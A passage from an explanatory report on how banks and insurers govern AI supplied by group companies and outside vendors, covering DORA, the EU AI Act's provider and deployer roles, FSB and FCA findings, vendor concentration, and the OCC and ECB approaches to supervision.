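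The definition of a technology service covers digital and data services provided continuously to internal or external users, so it would normally include an AI platform, even if the provider is a bank. The law firm Freshfields notes that a financial firm supplying such services to another must, in principle, accept the same mandatory contract terms as a technology company. It questions whether every financial service with a technological element should count, but a shared AI platform is a much clearer case than a payment that runs on software.

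Before the Portuguese bank joins the platform, it must therefore carry out due diligence on the Amsterdam company and check for conflicts of interest. It needs a written contract that describes the service, the service levels and where the data will be. If the platform supports a critical or important function, which lending is likely to be for a bank, the contract must also include performance targets, notice of developments that could materially affect the service, and rights of access, inspection and audit. The bank must have an exit plan and test it. These duties were written with outside suppliers in mind, and many groups have little experience of negotiating contracts between their own companies.

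The bank also has to list the arrangement in its own register of technology contracts, even if the parent signs a single contract for everyone. The European Union's *ITS on register of information* (2024), which sets the register's format, covers providers inside the group and contracts that one company signs for others in its group. When the group's assistant runs on a vendor's language model, the chain runs from the vendor to Amsterdam to Lisbon. Under the European Union's rules on subcontracting, such a chain cannot reduce the ultimate responsibility of the bank's management body.

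Group providers are exempt from one part of DORA. EU authorities can designate a major technology supplier as critical and oversee it directly, but not a company that mainly serves its own group. REGIS-TR, which keeps records of derivatives trades, asked the European Securities and Markets Authority whether it could therefore also leave group companies out of its assessment of concentration risk. ESMA (2024) rejected the question without answering it. Judging by DORA's wording, the answer is probably no, because the exemption concerns only designation. The Amsterdam company therefore has no direct EU overseer of this kind, so more depends on the checks by its sister banks and the group's supervisors.

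### What a subsidiary may delegate

DORA lets the Portuguese bank have its group verify its compliance with the rules on technology risk, but the bank remains fully responsible for that verification. The group can also draw up one strategy for choosing among vendors. The bank's management body must still approve and oversee the bank's risk framework, and its members must know enough about technology risk to assess it.

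The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes guidelines for banks and their supervisors across the EU, covers services that fall outside DORA. If 20 people in Amsterdam review fraud alerts for the Portuguese bank, their labour probably isn't a technology service, even though the software that raises the alerts is. The EBA (2025) proposed guidelines on third-party risk for such services, to update its 2019 outsourcing guidelines. Firms that responded asked for specific guidance on managing risk within groups, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The EBA has since published the final version, which focuses on critical or important functions.

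The 2019 guidelines still usefully describe how a group can do work centrally while each bank stays responsible. A group could assess a provider centrally, but each bank had to receive a summary and consider its own structure and risks before deciding. The group could also write a shared exit plan, as long as each bank was satisfied it would work for that bank. The companies had to set prices and other conditions at arm's length, as if they were unrelated, though these could reflect the savings from serving several banks at once. A bank could not outsource so much that it became an "empty shell".

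Under the EBA's separate guidelines on internal governance, a parent should consider the interests of each subsidiary as well as those of the group. Machado draws on the same guidelines when he asks for clear roles across the three lines of defence, and he wants the second line to assess the risks of important AI uses before they start. The Portuguese bank's own risk staff therefore need to look at the model, even if they rely on much of Amsterdam's work.

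### Switzerland allows more for common ownership

If the group also owned a bank in Zurich, that bank would be subject to the outsourcing circular of FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, which starts from the same principle. The bank would remain as responsible to FINMA as if it did the work itself. But it could take its ties to the group into account when applying some of the requirements, if it could show that the usual risks of outsourcing are absent or that other rules deal with them.

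The EU approach is stricter in form because DORA's mandatory contract terms apply however closely the companies are related. In Switzerland, a bank with good evidence of control could have a simpler arrangement with its sister company.

For AI, the practical difference between a group supplier and an outside one may be small. Common ownership makes a supplier less likely to hide information or raise its price sharply. It doesn't make a model trained on Dutch payslips better at reading Swiss ones, so the Zurich bank would struggle to show that there was no risk of the model misreading them.

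### Provider and deployer inside one group

The AI Act places different duties on providers and deployers, and a group can contain both. The Austrian regulator RTR explains that a provider puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a deployer for first use or starts using it itself. Each company in a group is a separate legal person, so an Amsterdam company that supplies a scoring system under its own name to the Portuguese bank is the provider, and the bank is the deployer.

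Apollo Research argues that it is still unclear whether the Act covers systems that a company develops and uses only internally. That doubt is weaker here because the system passes from one company to another. Under the Commission's guidelines, the Act's high-risk category of credit scoring is broad and includes systems that only evaluate creditworthiness or only produce a score, according to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

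The roles can change without anyone intending it. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) lists several ways in which an organisation that developed nothing can become a provider. Applied to the Dutch group, the results look like this:

| What happens | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam supplies a scoring system under its own name | Amsterdam company | Portuguese bank |
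| The Portuguese bank puts its own brand on that system | Portuguese bank | Portuguese bank |
| The Portuguese bank substantially modifies that system | Portuguese bank | Portuguese bank |
| The Portuguese bank turns the group's general assistant into a tool for scoring applicants | Portuguese bank | Portuguese bank |
| The Portuguese bank has Amsterdam develop a scoring system for it | Depends on the facts | Portuguese bank |

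The general assistant is probably the most dangerous case. If a loan officer in Lisbon writes instructions that make the assistant rate applicants from one to ten, and colleagues start using them, the bank may become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to document, test and monitor the system, which nobody in Lisbon has the skills to do. The original provider would normally have to help, but under Article 25 it need not hand over documentation if it clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The gateway can prevent much of this by blocking unapproved uses.

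Branding is easier to deal with because the Act lets the companies agree by contract that the original provider will keep its duties. The last row in the table is harder. Someone who "has an AI system developed" and puts it into service under their own name can be its provider, but *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that it is unclear how much control or involvement this requires when someone else does the development. A group should settle the question in writing before the project starts.

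Assigning the roles correctly helps with local errors. Article 10 requires a provider to use data that reflect the geographical setting in which a high-risk system will operate, as far as its purpose requires. If Amsterdam is the provider and intends the system for Portugal, it can't leave responsibility for Portuguese payslips to the bank alone. The bank must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative. Article 27 also requires it to assess how a credit-scoring system could affect people's fundamental rights, although it may reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases.

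These duties don't apply to credit scoring until December 2027. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high-risk AI finally published* explains that high-risk systems already on the market are also exempt until someone significantly changes their design. On a shared platform, one redesign in Amsterdam could end the exemption for every subsidiary.

### Dividing the work

A sensible division is for the group to do the work that is the same everywhere and for the subsidiary to make the decisions that depend on its own customers. The group in Amsterdam would choose vendors, run the gateway, test security and general performance, and supply the documents and tools for local tests. The Portuguese bank would decide whether to use a model, for which purposes, and with how much human review.

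Those decisions mean little unless the bank can refuse an update. It needs enough notice, perhaps 30 days, and if it hasn't approved the new version by the deadline, the gateway should keep sending the bank's requests to the old one. Urgent security fixes need an exception. Amsterdam could install them at once, provided the bank can switch off any use it no longer trusts.

The veto has drawbacks. If ten subsidiaries stay on ten different versions, the central team has to maintain all ten, and the group loses much of the uniformity it wanted from a shared system. Vendors also retire old models. A group might therefore let a subsidiary stay on an old version for 90 days, after which it must accept the update or stop using the model for that purpose.

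Directors appointed by the parent may hesitate to use a veto against it. It helps if the bank's head of risk can make the first refusal, any appeal goes to the bank's own board rather than the platform team, and the board includes some independent members. The supervisor could also ask for a list of past refusals. If there are none after five years, the platform may be excellent, or refusing it may harm people's careers.

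Local validation gives the Portuguese bank the evidence it would need to refuse the model. Amsterdam can provide a test environment and its own results, but people who answer to the bank should choose the test files, decide the correct answers and set the pass mark. If the platform team picked the 200 files, it might choose the same kinds of documents it used to build the model.

The bank also needs a named owner who can read the dashboard, is told about updates and has the authority to pause the system. The Luxembourg law firm Elvinger Hoss' *AI strategy* asks whether this should be an existing technology officer or a new post. For most subsidiaries an existing post is probably enough, since DORA already requires all but the smallest firms to have someone monitor their technology contracts. The owner should work for the subsidiary, because a manager who covers Portugal from Amsterdam will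 find it harder to stop a launch that the rest of the department has worked on for a year.

The right to leave the platform matters most when the group itself is in trouble or sells the subsidiary. Elvinger Hoss warns that leaving may be particularly hard when a firm has tailored an AI system to its business and connected it to its other systems. The Portuguese bank is unlikely to have a second language model ready, but it doesn't always need one. It could keep an older scorecard for lending decisions and have staff read loan files for a few weeks. It should try this for a day or two each year, partly to check that staff still know how to do it. The contract should also oblige Amsterdam to continue the service during a transition and to hand over the bank's data and logs.

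### Subsidiaries without the staff

Many subsidiaries are too small to use all these rights, and some, including in Luxembourg, have no IT staff of their own. Some banks already find the ordinary rules burdensome. *Response to consultation on draft Guidelines*, a submission to the EBA's consultation on third-party risk, objects that the wider scope would make banks monitor many more relationships, a particular burden for small and non-complex ones. The submission concerns services other than technology, but the same few employees often have to monitor both kinds.

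The basic test is feasible for a bank with 20,000 borrowers. At 20 minutes a file, 200 files take about 67 hours. Four tests a year would take around 270 hours, roughly a sixth of one full-time job. But this test only finds large failures. To distinguish a 3% error rate from a 2% one reasonably reliably, the bank would need about 1,400 files and 470 hours per test. A small subsidiary will often have to accept that uncertainty, or collect results over several years and hope the model doesn't change too much in the meantime.

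Several small subsidiaries can share validators. For example, five banks might pay for two specialists who report to the banks' heads of risk. The head of the platform couldn't promote or dismiss them. DORA permits this kind of delegation within the group and lets firms apply its rules in proportion to their size and risk. The specialists would still need someone local to explain the payslips.

A shortage of staff is a weak excuse, because a licence requires the company to have enough people to run it. The parent chose to have a bank in Portugal and can pay for a part-time owner and a few weeks of testing. If the parent won't pay, the bank can use the platform to search its own procedures or draft internal memos, where a wrong answer usually does little harm, and leave decisions about customers to a system that its staff can check.

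## Relying on established vendors

If the Portuguese bank left its group's platform, it would have to buy from someone else. Its parent also buys from outside, since the assistant the parent offers the group runs on another company's language model. Many firms prefer an established or "proven" vendor, one that already serves other banks and insurers. Most of the good reasons for this concern the vendor's reliability as a company, but a firm also needs to know how well the product will do the particular job the firm needs done.

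### What an established vendor offers

The best reason to buy from an established vendor is access to leading language models, which very few banks could train themselves. A bank that insists on building everything itself will work with much weaker models.

Security is another reason to rely on an established vendor. A large vendor can employ hundreds of security engineers, while a small bank may have two. The vendor can also pay for outside audits that no single customer could arrange. For example, certification to the AI standard ISO/IEC 42001 requires an independent audit of how a company manages its AI systems.

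A vendor's other customers also help to find faults. Suppose 200 banks each run 3,000 loan files a month through the same product, and it misreads one file in 10,000 in the same way. A single bank would encounter the error about once every three months and might dismiss it as a fluke. Together the banks would encounter it about 60 times a month, so the vendor has a good chance of hearing about it, provided the banks notice the errors and report them.

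Established vendors also know what banks have to ask. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies* (2026) reports that many young technology companies don't know the rules their bank customers must follow. These companies may be unprepared for audits or detailed questions, which frustrates banks as much as a dominant vendor's refusal to answer. The association, a US trade body, wrote the paper with three other industry groups after a roundtable of banks, vendors and current and former regulators.

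Building a tool in-house does not guarantee safety either. The hackers who robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 hijacked one of its own AI tools during the theft, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026).

### What the customer cannot see

Vendors of commercial models usually withhold the training data and the model's internal parameters, and even full access might not explain a particular answer. The FSB's June draft describes an insurer that bought a language model for its claims staff from a vendor that admitted it did not fully understand how the model produced its outputs.

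A vendor's product can also change after a firm buys it. FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokerage firms, publishes its supervisory findings each year, most recently in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). According to PYMNTS's *FINRA Flags Gaps in Oversight as Gen AI Expands Across Financial Operations*, examiners found that firms did not consistently reassess the risk when vendors updated models or added features, and that some firms could not clearly explain which models they were using.

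Many of these firms used generative AI that came inside a vendor's wider product, without ever having chosen a model themselves. For example, a customer database might gain a "summarise" button in a routine update. PYMNTS reports that such firms often lacked a detailed understanding of how the tool handled their data, or whether it learned from what staff typed into it. It gives no figures for how common these problems were.

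British firms described similar trouble to the Financial Conduct Authority. The FCA's *Cyber Coordination Group insights 2025* (2026) summarises a year of discussions in a programme of up to 140 firms. Members could see little of how their suppliers were using AI, and suppliers engaged with them inconsistently, so members risked inheriting weaknesses they didn't know about. The document can't show how many firms had this problem, because the FCA didn't survey or inspect them for it. But the people in these groups run their firms' cyber security and have little reason to tell a regulator they know less than they do.

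A vendor usually relies on other suppliers. An insurer might buy claims software from a company that rents a language model from an AI developer, which rents computers from a cloud provider. The insurer has a contract only with the software company. If the AI developer retires the model, the insurer may not find out until the software starts assessing claims differently.

Changing vendors also becomes harder with time, because staff write instructions to suit one model and programmers connect it to other systems. If a bank uses a model for 60 tasks and needs three days to adapt and retest each one, switching takes 180 working days, not counting price negotiations. The vendor can estimate this too, and may raise its price accordingly.

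### What a good record can establish

A vendor's record with other regulated firms is decent evidence that it will stay in business, provide support and protect data, because those qualities carry over from one customer to the next. The record is evidence of accuracy only if the new customer's cases resemble those of earlier customers.

Suppose a vendor tests its summariser on 5,000 loan files and finds 50 serious errors, which makes the product 99% accurate. Only 100 of the files contained a guarantee for someone else's debt, and the product missed 30 of those guarantees. The other 20 errors came from the remaining 4,900 files. The Ohio bank now buys the product for small-business loans, where 40% of files contain a guarantee. Its expected error rate is

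0.40 × 30% + 0.60 × 0.4% ≈ 12%

The vendor's 99% figure was true, but the product is still wrong on about one in eight Ohio files. The bank could have worked this out before buying if the vendor had broken down its results by file type.

References from other banks have the same limit, and they depend on what those banks noticed. If forty customers have no complaints, the product may work, or they may all have stopped reading the original files.

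Certificates usually don't cover how well a vendor's model performs. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI, so a vendor can hold it and still sell a model that misses guarantees. The FSB's draft acknowledges that existing certificates and disclosures generally aren't tailored to finance. A disclosure may describe how the vendor built a model and what it can do, without explaining how a bank can connect it safely to its own systems.

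Results also depend on the customer's own resources. In the FCA's *Frontier AI cyber resilience* (September 2026), firms that had used the most advanced models to look for security weaknesses said the model mattered less than their own tools, controls and expert staff. Without these, the models produced long lists of possible flaws that nobody could check or rank. This evidence is self-reported and covers only one kind of use, but it suggests that a product that works well at a bank with 50 security specialists may work less well at a bank with two.

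### Checks before purchase

According to DIGIT's summary, the FSB's final practice on third parties asks firms to manage their dependence on outside AI providers, taking account of performance, transparency, data quality, supply chain concentration and business continuity. The FSB added further considerations on third-party risk after its consultation. The June draft has the most detail on the steps, starting from the ordinary rules for suppliers and adding what is specific to AI.

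Before buying, the firm should find out what the model is for, what uses the vendor prohibits, what data went into it and where it tends to fail. Vendors often publish some of this in a "model card" or "system card", a short summary of a model's abilities and limits. The draft describes large international banks that ask vendors for a standard set of disclosures, with more questions for riskier uses. These banks also distinguish between models they will customise, models they will use unchanged, and AI built into a wider product. They are cautious about the label "open source", since some models that carry it have restrictive licences or lack much of the information a reviewer would want.

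The draft also suggests asking about the vendor's own suppliers, for instance how the vendor has tested its ability to cope with a severe shortage of hardware or energy. Because AI now finds software flaws faster, some firms in the FCA's September review were asking suppliers how they check these findings, how they tell customers about them and whether they can fix flaws quickly.

If the vendor won't answer, the firm has to compensate. It can test more before launch, start with uses where mistakes do little harm, or require approval for certain actions. The FSB calls these substitutes "sub-optimal", and accepts that a firm may have to do without the product if they don't reduce the risk enough. The insurer with the unexplained model compensated by having it draw on the insurer's own documents, giving it to only some claims staff, requiring a qualified person to check every output, and letting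 no output go directly to customers.

### Contract terms

Much of what a customer can't see, it can ask for in the contract. Four kinds of term are particularly important for AI.

The firm and its supervisor both need the right to inspect the vendor's records and controls. A vendor with 3,000 bank customers can't host a separate audit for each one, so the FSB's draft accepts independent auditors and pooled audits, in which several customers share one inspection.

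A firm's contract with an AI vendor should specify whether the vendor may train models on the firm's data, how long it keeps prompts and answers, in which countries it processes them, and how it returns the data when the contract ends. According to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Annual Regulatory Oversight Report Highlights GenAI and Cyber Threats*, one effective practice FINRA observed is keeping an inventory of the data each vendor can access. This inventory is most useful when a vendor reports a breach, and FINRA noted a rise in cyberattacks and outages at vendors that support important systems.

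**Notice of changes.** A contract that promises "reasonable notice of material changes" lets the vendor decide what is material. A bank is better off with a fixed notice period and a right to stay on the old version for a while, the same terms a subsidiary needs on a group platform. Many AI developers let customers choose a dated version of a model instead of always getting the newest. The bank's programmers should do so, because otherwise the model can change without any action by the bank.

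The vendor should name the subcontractors its service depends on, pass the bank's requirements down to them and warn the bank before replacing one. The bank needs the right to end the contract if it objects to the replacement.

Vendors may also offer indemnities, which are promises to pay for certain losses. These can reimburse the bank, but they do not help an applicant whom a faulty model has refused. According to PYMNTS, FINRA noted that relying on a vendor's contractual assurances was no substitute for continuing oversight.

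### Testing on the firm's own files, and again after every update

The Ohio bank should test with its own loan files, including plenty with guarantees. It should also run the same file several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The FSB's draft suggests repeating queries hours or days apart to see whether the output is stable.

The bank should then keep those files, with the correct answers, and run them through every new version. Suppose it has 400 files, and the old version got 10 wrong while the new one gets 20 wrong. Because both versions read the same files, the bank can compare the results file by file. Say the new version fails on 12 files that the old one read correctly, and correctly reads 2 that the old one got wrong. If the versions were equally good, these 14 files should split roughly evenly, and the probability of a split of 12 to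 2 or worse, in either direction, would be about 1.3%. If the two totals had instead come from separate samples, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so the vendor could dismiss it as chance.

The 12 new failures are also the best guide to what has changed. If nine of them are files with guarantees, the bank knows where to look and what to send the vendor.

All this depends on the bank knowing when a vendor has released a new version. Some of the large banks in the FSB's draft read vendors' release notes to catch AI features they haven't approved. A bank can also run 20 of its files through the system every night and investigate if the answers suddenly change, which gives it some protection if a vendor forgets to announce an update.

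### A fallback and a tested exit

A fallback keeps work going during an outage, while an exit plan covers a permanent end to the vendor's service. The FSB's draft suggests using another vendor or doing the work manually in either case.

Manual work is the simpler choice if the bank has enough people. Suppose Ohio's officers handle 120 files a day, and each file takes 25 minutes longer without a summary. The extra 50 hours of work a day would require six more officers. The bank could borrow six people for two days by postponing other work, but probably not for two months.

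A second vendor's model can take over for longer, but only if the bank has prepared it. Instructions written for one model may work badly on another, so the bank has to run the 400 test files through both. It should also check that the two vendors don't depend on the same cloud provider, or both could fail in the same outage.

The bank could test its exit from the vendor by moving one real use to the replacement for a week and recording what breaks. Firms in the FCA's discussion groups found that tests in live systems, or realistic copies of them, revealed problems that tabletop exercises had missed, such as firewall settings.

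### Which of these DORA requires

DORA has applied to EU financial firms since January 2025. Its requirements are strictest where a technology service supports a "critical or important function", meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, services or legal compliance.

| Control | What DORA requires | What it largely leaves to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Checks before purchase | Due diligence, an assessment of concentration risk and appropriate security standards at the vendor | How much to ask about the model itself |
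| Audit | Rights of access, inspection and audit for critical or important functions | Audit rights for lesser services |
| Data use | Terms on data protection, location and return | A ban on training models with the firm's data, beyond what data protection law requires |
| Notice of changes | For critical or important functions, notice of developments that could materially affect the vendor's ability to meet agreed service levels | Notice of every new model version |
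| Subcontractors | Terms on whether and how the vendor may subcontract critical or important functions | Direct monitoring of every company in the chain |
| The firm's own tests | Security and resilience tests, and controlled testing of changes to the firm's systems | Tests of a model's accuracy on the firm's own cases |
| Fallback and exit | Continuity plans with yearly tests, and a tested exit plan for critical or important functions | Whether to keep a second model ready |

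The duty to give notice of changes refers to the agreed service levels, which technology contracts often define by availability and response time. This leaves a gap that matters for AI, because a new version could answer within two seconds, leave out the guarantees and still meet those levels. The bank can close the gap by adding a measure of accuracy to the service levels, if the vendor will accept one.

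The EU also decided not to make firms monitor their entire supply chain. In January 2025 the European Commission rejected a draft of the detailed rules on subcontracting because its article on monitoring the chain went beyond what DORA authorised. Firms must still assess the subcontractors that support critical or important functions, and their contracts must let them object to material changes.

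DORA is mainly about keeping technology secure and available. Whether a vendor's model refuses the right loan applicants falls mostly under the AI Act, consumer law and the rules on credit risk.

### Many firms and few suppliers

A firm can do everything in the table and still depend on the same company as its competitors. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 76% of financial firms used OpenAI, 57% used Google, 35% used Anthropic and 15% used the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The top three cloud providers served more than 80% of firms.

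The four model shares add up to 183%, so the average firm used nearly two of these developers. This is only mildly reassuring, because a firm that uses OpenAI for customer service and Google for writing software doesn't have a backup for either. The survey also did not measure how quickly firms could switch developers. Regulators depend on these developers too, as 48% of those surveyed used OpenAI. Across all respondents, including vendors, the share was 69%, according to PYMNTS.

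Vendor concentration can benefit each firm but harm the financial system. For example, if 20 banks each run their own AI system, and each system fails on 10 random days a year, five or more banks would be down on the same day about once in 16 years, and all 20 practically never. If the banks all move to one vendor that fails on only two days a year, each bank has 80% fewer outages, but all 20 fail together twice a year. If they all use the same backup vendor, it receives 20 banks' worth of extra traffic within minutes and may fail as well.

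In the Cambridge survey, 43% of regulators worried about concentration, against 28% of firms. This may be because a bank bears the losses from its own outage but has little reason to consider the added harm of failing on the same day as other firms.

In 2024, the FSB named dependence on third parties and the concentration of providers as key vulnerabilities. *FSB issues fourth AI report* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025) explains that the FSB's October 2025 report looked at how authorities can monitor these vulnerabilities. According to Paperjam, an ECB analysis from November 2026 describes how AI concentrates banks' and funds' activities with a few American suppliers, and how the effects of an outage, or of similar investment decisions by many firms, could spread. The ECB advises firms to map their dependence on AI and cloud providers, plan fallbacks across several providers and regions, and strengthen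 their monitoring of models. A bank can follow this advice without agreeing on how likely such problems are.

Members of the FCA's groups, especially complex multinationals, struggled to keep an accurate map of everything they depended on. Some mapped only the systems behind their most critical services, which seems a sensible compromise.

### Official oversight of critical providers

No single bank can supervise Microsoft, so the EU does part of the supervision centrally. Under DORA, the three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets designate technology providers as critical. They consider how much harm a failure would do, how many important firms rely on the provider for critical functions, and how easily those firms could replace it. One of the three authorities leads oversight of each critical provider and can demand information, carry out inspections and issue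 recommendations.

The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, SAP and Bloomberg, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank that uses a language model through one of the listed cloud providers therefore has a company subject to oversight in its supply chain, although the model's developer may not be subject to it. The authorities must update the list every year.

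The overseer can fine a provider up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day that the provider withholds information or obstructs an inspection, for at most six months. But it can't force the provider to follow a recommendation. If the provider refuses and explains why, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service. That threat would be hard to carry out when thousands of firms rely on the same cloud.

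Britain has a similar regime, whose rules took effect in January 2025. The Treasury designates the critical providers, and the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA oversee them. By January 2026 the Treasury had not designated any. That month the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the delay and urged the Treasury to designate the AI and cloud providers that matter most to the sector.

Neither regime relieves a bank of its own duties. The overseers check whether a provider is secure and can recover from a failure, but they won't tell the Ohio bank's Dutch parent whether a model reads guarantees correctly.

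### The banks' reply

Banks object that much of this assumes bargaining power they don't have. The Consumer Bankers Association and other groups argue in a joint paper that a bank can't credibly threaten to leave a dominant cloud or AI provider, because there is often no alternative. Small and mid-sized banks have the most trouble, but the groups find the same problem at banks of all sizes. A bank may ask for test results and a list of subcontractors and receive neither. The groups want regulators to stop criticising banks for lacking information that they can't obtain.

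The groups also reject direct responsibility for vendors' suppliers. A bank has no contract with these companies and may face legal obstacles to reading their contracts with its vendor. The groups accept that a bank should check how its direct vendor manages subcontractors, and that the vendor should pass the bank's requirements down the chain. The EU's final rules are close to this position, although some roundtable participants thought DORA too prescriptive.

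The groups also argue that checks before purchase made sense when a bank had a manageable number of vendors with stable products. AI models change continually, and even a vendor acting in good faith may be unable to supply the documents an examiner expects. The groups want banks to rely more on continuous monitoring and on "circuit breakers", the controls, contract rights and backups that let a bank detect a fault, isolate the system and switch to an alternative. They admit that good tools for real-time monitoring are still at an early stage.

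The complaint about bargaining power is credible, since the FCA's firms, which had no part in the American paper, also reported difficulty negotiating with suppliers. But it is a weaker reason for regulators to lighten their expectations. If they excuse every bank that can't obtain a model's test results, vendors lose one of their main reasons to provide them. The roundtable's evidence supports this, because banks said that citing detailed US guidance helped them get information from vendors, and they feared losing that leverage if regulators shortened the guidance. A mandatory list of contract terms like DORA's should give them even more leverage. A bank that can't get the information can usually still avoid using the product in decisions about customers.

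The groups' most useful proposal is for regulators to support shared standards and certification. At present, many banks may each send the same vendor their own version of the same questionnaire. One thorough assessment of the vendor's security, data handling and subcontractors could replace most of these questionnaires, and would give a small bank better information than it could get alone. The FSB's draft similarly suggests that financial firms, authorities and vendors jointly develop model cards for the financial sector. It also mentions a British template that divides responsibility for AI between vendor and customer.

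A shared certificate would be most valuable if it covered how the vendor handles updates, including how much notice it gives and which tests it runs before a release. The certifier would need to be independent of the vendors that pay for the assessment. It would also need to repeat the assessment often, since a certificate issued in March is weak evidence about a model released in June. Even then, the certificate would cover Ohio's small-business loans only if the assessment included files with guarantees.

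## How supervisors examine these arrangements

A supervisor will eventually ask the Ohio bank how it knows that its assistant reads guarantees correctly. Supervisors can demand records, interview staff and inspect premises, so they can check claims that survey researchers have to take on trust. They disagree about how much to put in writing beforehand and what counts as proof that a control works.

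### American examiners asked questions before they had a text

In April 2026, three US bank regulators issued model risk guidance that replaced a text from 2011. The OCC and the Federal Reserve wrote the older guidance together, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026). The OCC also withdrew several related documents, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models and the model risk booklet in its handbook (OCC, 2026).

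Because the new guidance excludes generative AI and agents, examiners had no specific text on the fastest-changing kinds of AI for more than six months. The American Banker opinion column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticised the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out many of the hard questions themselves, especially those about agents. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, was less worried, arguing in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners had tools they could use.

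By July, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking about AI in every routine examination, according to a Reuters story based on three unnamed people and relayed by Tolomia in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (2026). Examiners asked what technical limits a bank had set on its models, how people reviewed the output, whether the bank had a kill switch and which staff could use it. They also asked whether vendors and their subcontractors met standards comparable to the bank's own, and how the bank would disentangle itself from a vendor whose system had been compromised.

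Another question was whether AI tools use information they have no permission to access. Suppose the Ohio bank's assistant can search all the bank's documents. It might find a note about an applicant's illness in an old complaint file and mention it in a loan summary. The summary would be accurate, but it would use the note without approval, and the officer might not realise where the information came from.

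The agencies treated these conversations mainly as fact-finding and did not require particular practices. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that regulators should assess whether their guidance was "fit for the future".

### The OCC's framework for its examiners

The OCC published a fuller framework on 4 November 2026 and introduced it in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new name for artificial intelligence, adopted following an executive order, and does not imply superhuman ability. The framework is mostly about generative AI and agents, which the April guidance left out.

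It has sixteen components, which the OCC groups into six pillars. Two of the components, human control and cybersecurity, appear under two pillars each:

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if its output or action is wrong | Risk classification and criticality |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human in the loop and on the loop; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
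| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance and accountability; human in the loop and on the loop; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge |

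As a general principle, controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow. A bank may classify a use by those consequences, how much agency the system has and how closely people oversee it. The sophistication of the technology matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

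Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors, including whether the bank can reverse the decision, how sensitive the data are, and which systems the AI has permission to use. The OCC also provides an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers.

The Ohio bank's search tool for the staff handbook can waste an employee's time. The loan assistant takes no action itself, but a missing guarantee can lead to a bad loan that the bank can't easily undo. A short script that pays suppliers' invoices is the simplest of the three systems, but it sends money out of the bank without anyone checking the payments. By the OCC's criteria, the script probably needs the tightest limits and the search tool the loosest.

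Some of the components would expose weaknesses that are easy to miss in a policy. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, a human on the loop needs the "practical ability to intervene". A manager who reads a weekly report on an agent that makes payments within seconds lacks that ability. Performance monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance, so it would pick up a summariser that is 99% accurate overall but misses 30% of guarantees. The resilience component also covers AI agents that belong to customers or other outsiders and contact the bank through its ordinary channels.

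None of the sixteen headings mentions corporate groups, but 2023 US guidance on third parties counts services from affiliates, such as the Ohio bank's Dutch parent, as third-party relationships. Federal law also requires the bank to deal with its parent on market terms, so an examiner can ask what the bank pays for the assistant and what it gets in return.

The OCC is careful to limit the framework's force. It sets no expectations for banks, and banks need not use it to assess themselves, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) explains. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and they should adjust their work to the bank's size and complexity. In practice, most large banks will probably prepare for the sixteen subjects anyway, since they now know what their examiners may ask about. (The OCC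 used AI to help write the framework, and a person reviewed and approved the text.)

### What the ECB looks for

The ECB collects data each year on how many large banks use AI. In workshops, such as those with 13 banks in 2025, supervisors can question the people who work with the systems. The ECB also conducts targeted reviews and on-site inspections, in which a team can read files and see whether staff follow the procedures. Machado said in February 2026 that reviews and inspections over the previous two years had confirmed the rise in AI use, and that credit scoring and fraud detection had received particular attention.

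The closer checks matter because banks tend to rate themselves highly. Many in the workshops considered themselves well equipped to manage AI's risks, and Machado accepted that their long experience with models was an asset. But he described governance as uneven across banks and uses. He wanted clearer accountability for decisions made with AI, better oversight by senior managers, and stronger challenge from risk, compliance and audit staff.

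His concern about fragmented ownership is easy to test. Suppose the Portuguese bank wrongly refuses a customer because the group's model multiplied a monthly payslip by 12. IT in Lisbon keeps the connection running, data scientists in Amsterdam maintain the model, the lending unit makes the decision and compliance wrote the policy. An inspector can ask each team who could have prevented that refusal. If all four name somebody else, the bank has no owner for the system, even if its organisation chart names one.

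Machado applied a similarly practical test to explanations. Decision-makers should understand what drives a model's output, and risk managers should be able to challenge it, auditors to review it independently, and senior managers to take responsibility for its use. A technical document that only its author can follow would not meet most of these needs. He also treated bias as a possible threat to the bank itself, because a model that systematically misjudges some borrowers can misprice risk.

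In its 2025 guide on cloud outsourcing, the ECB says banks should depend less on a cloud provider's proprietary technology and keep tested alternatives for critical functions.

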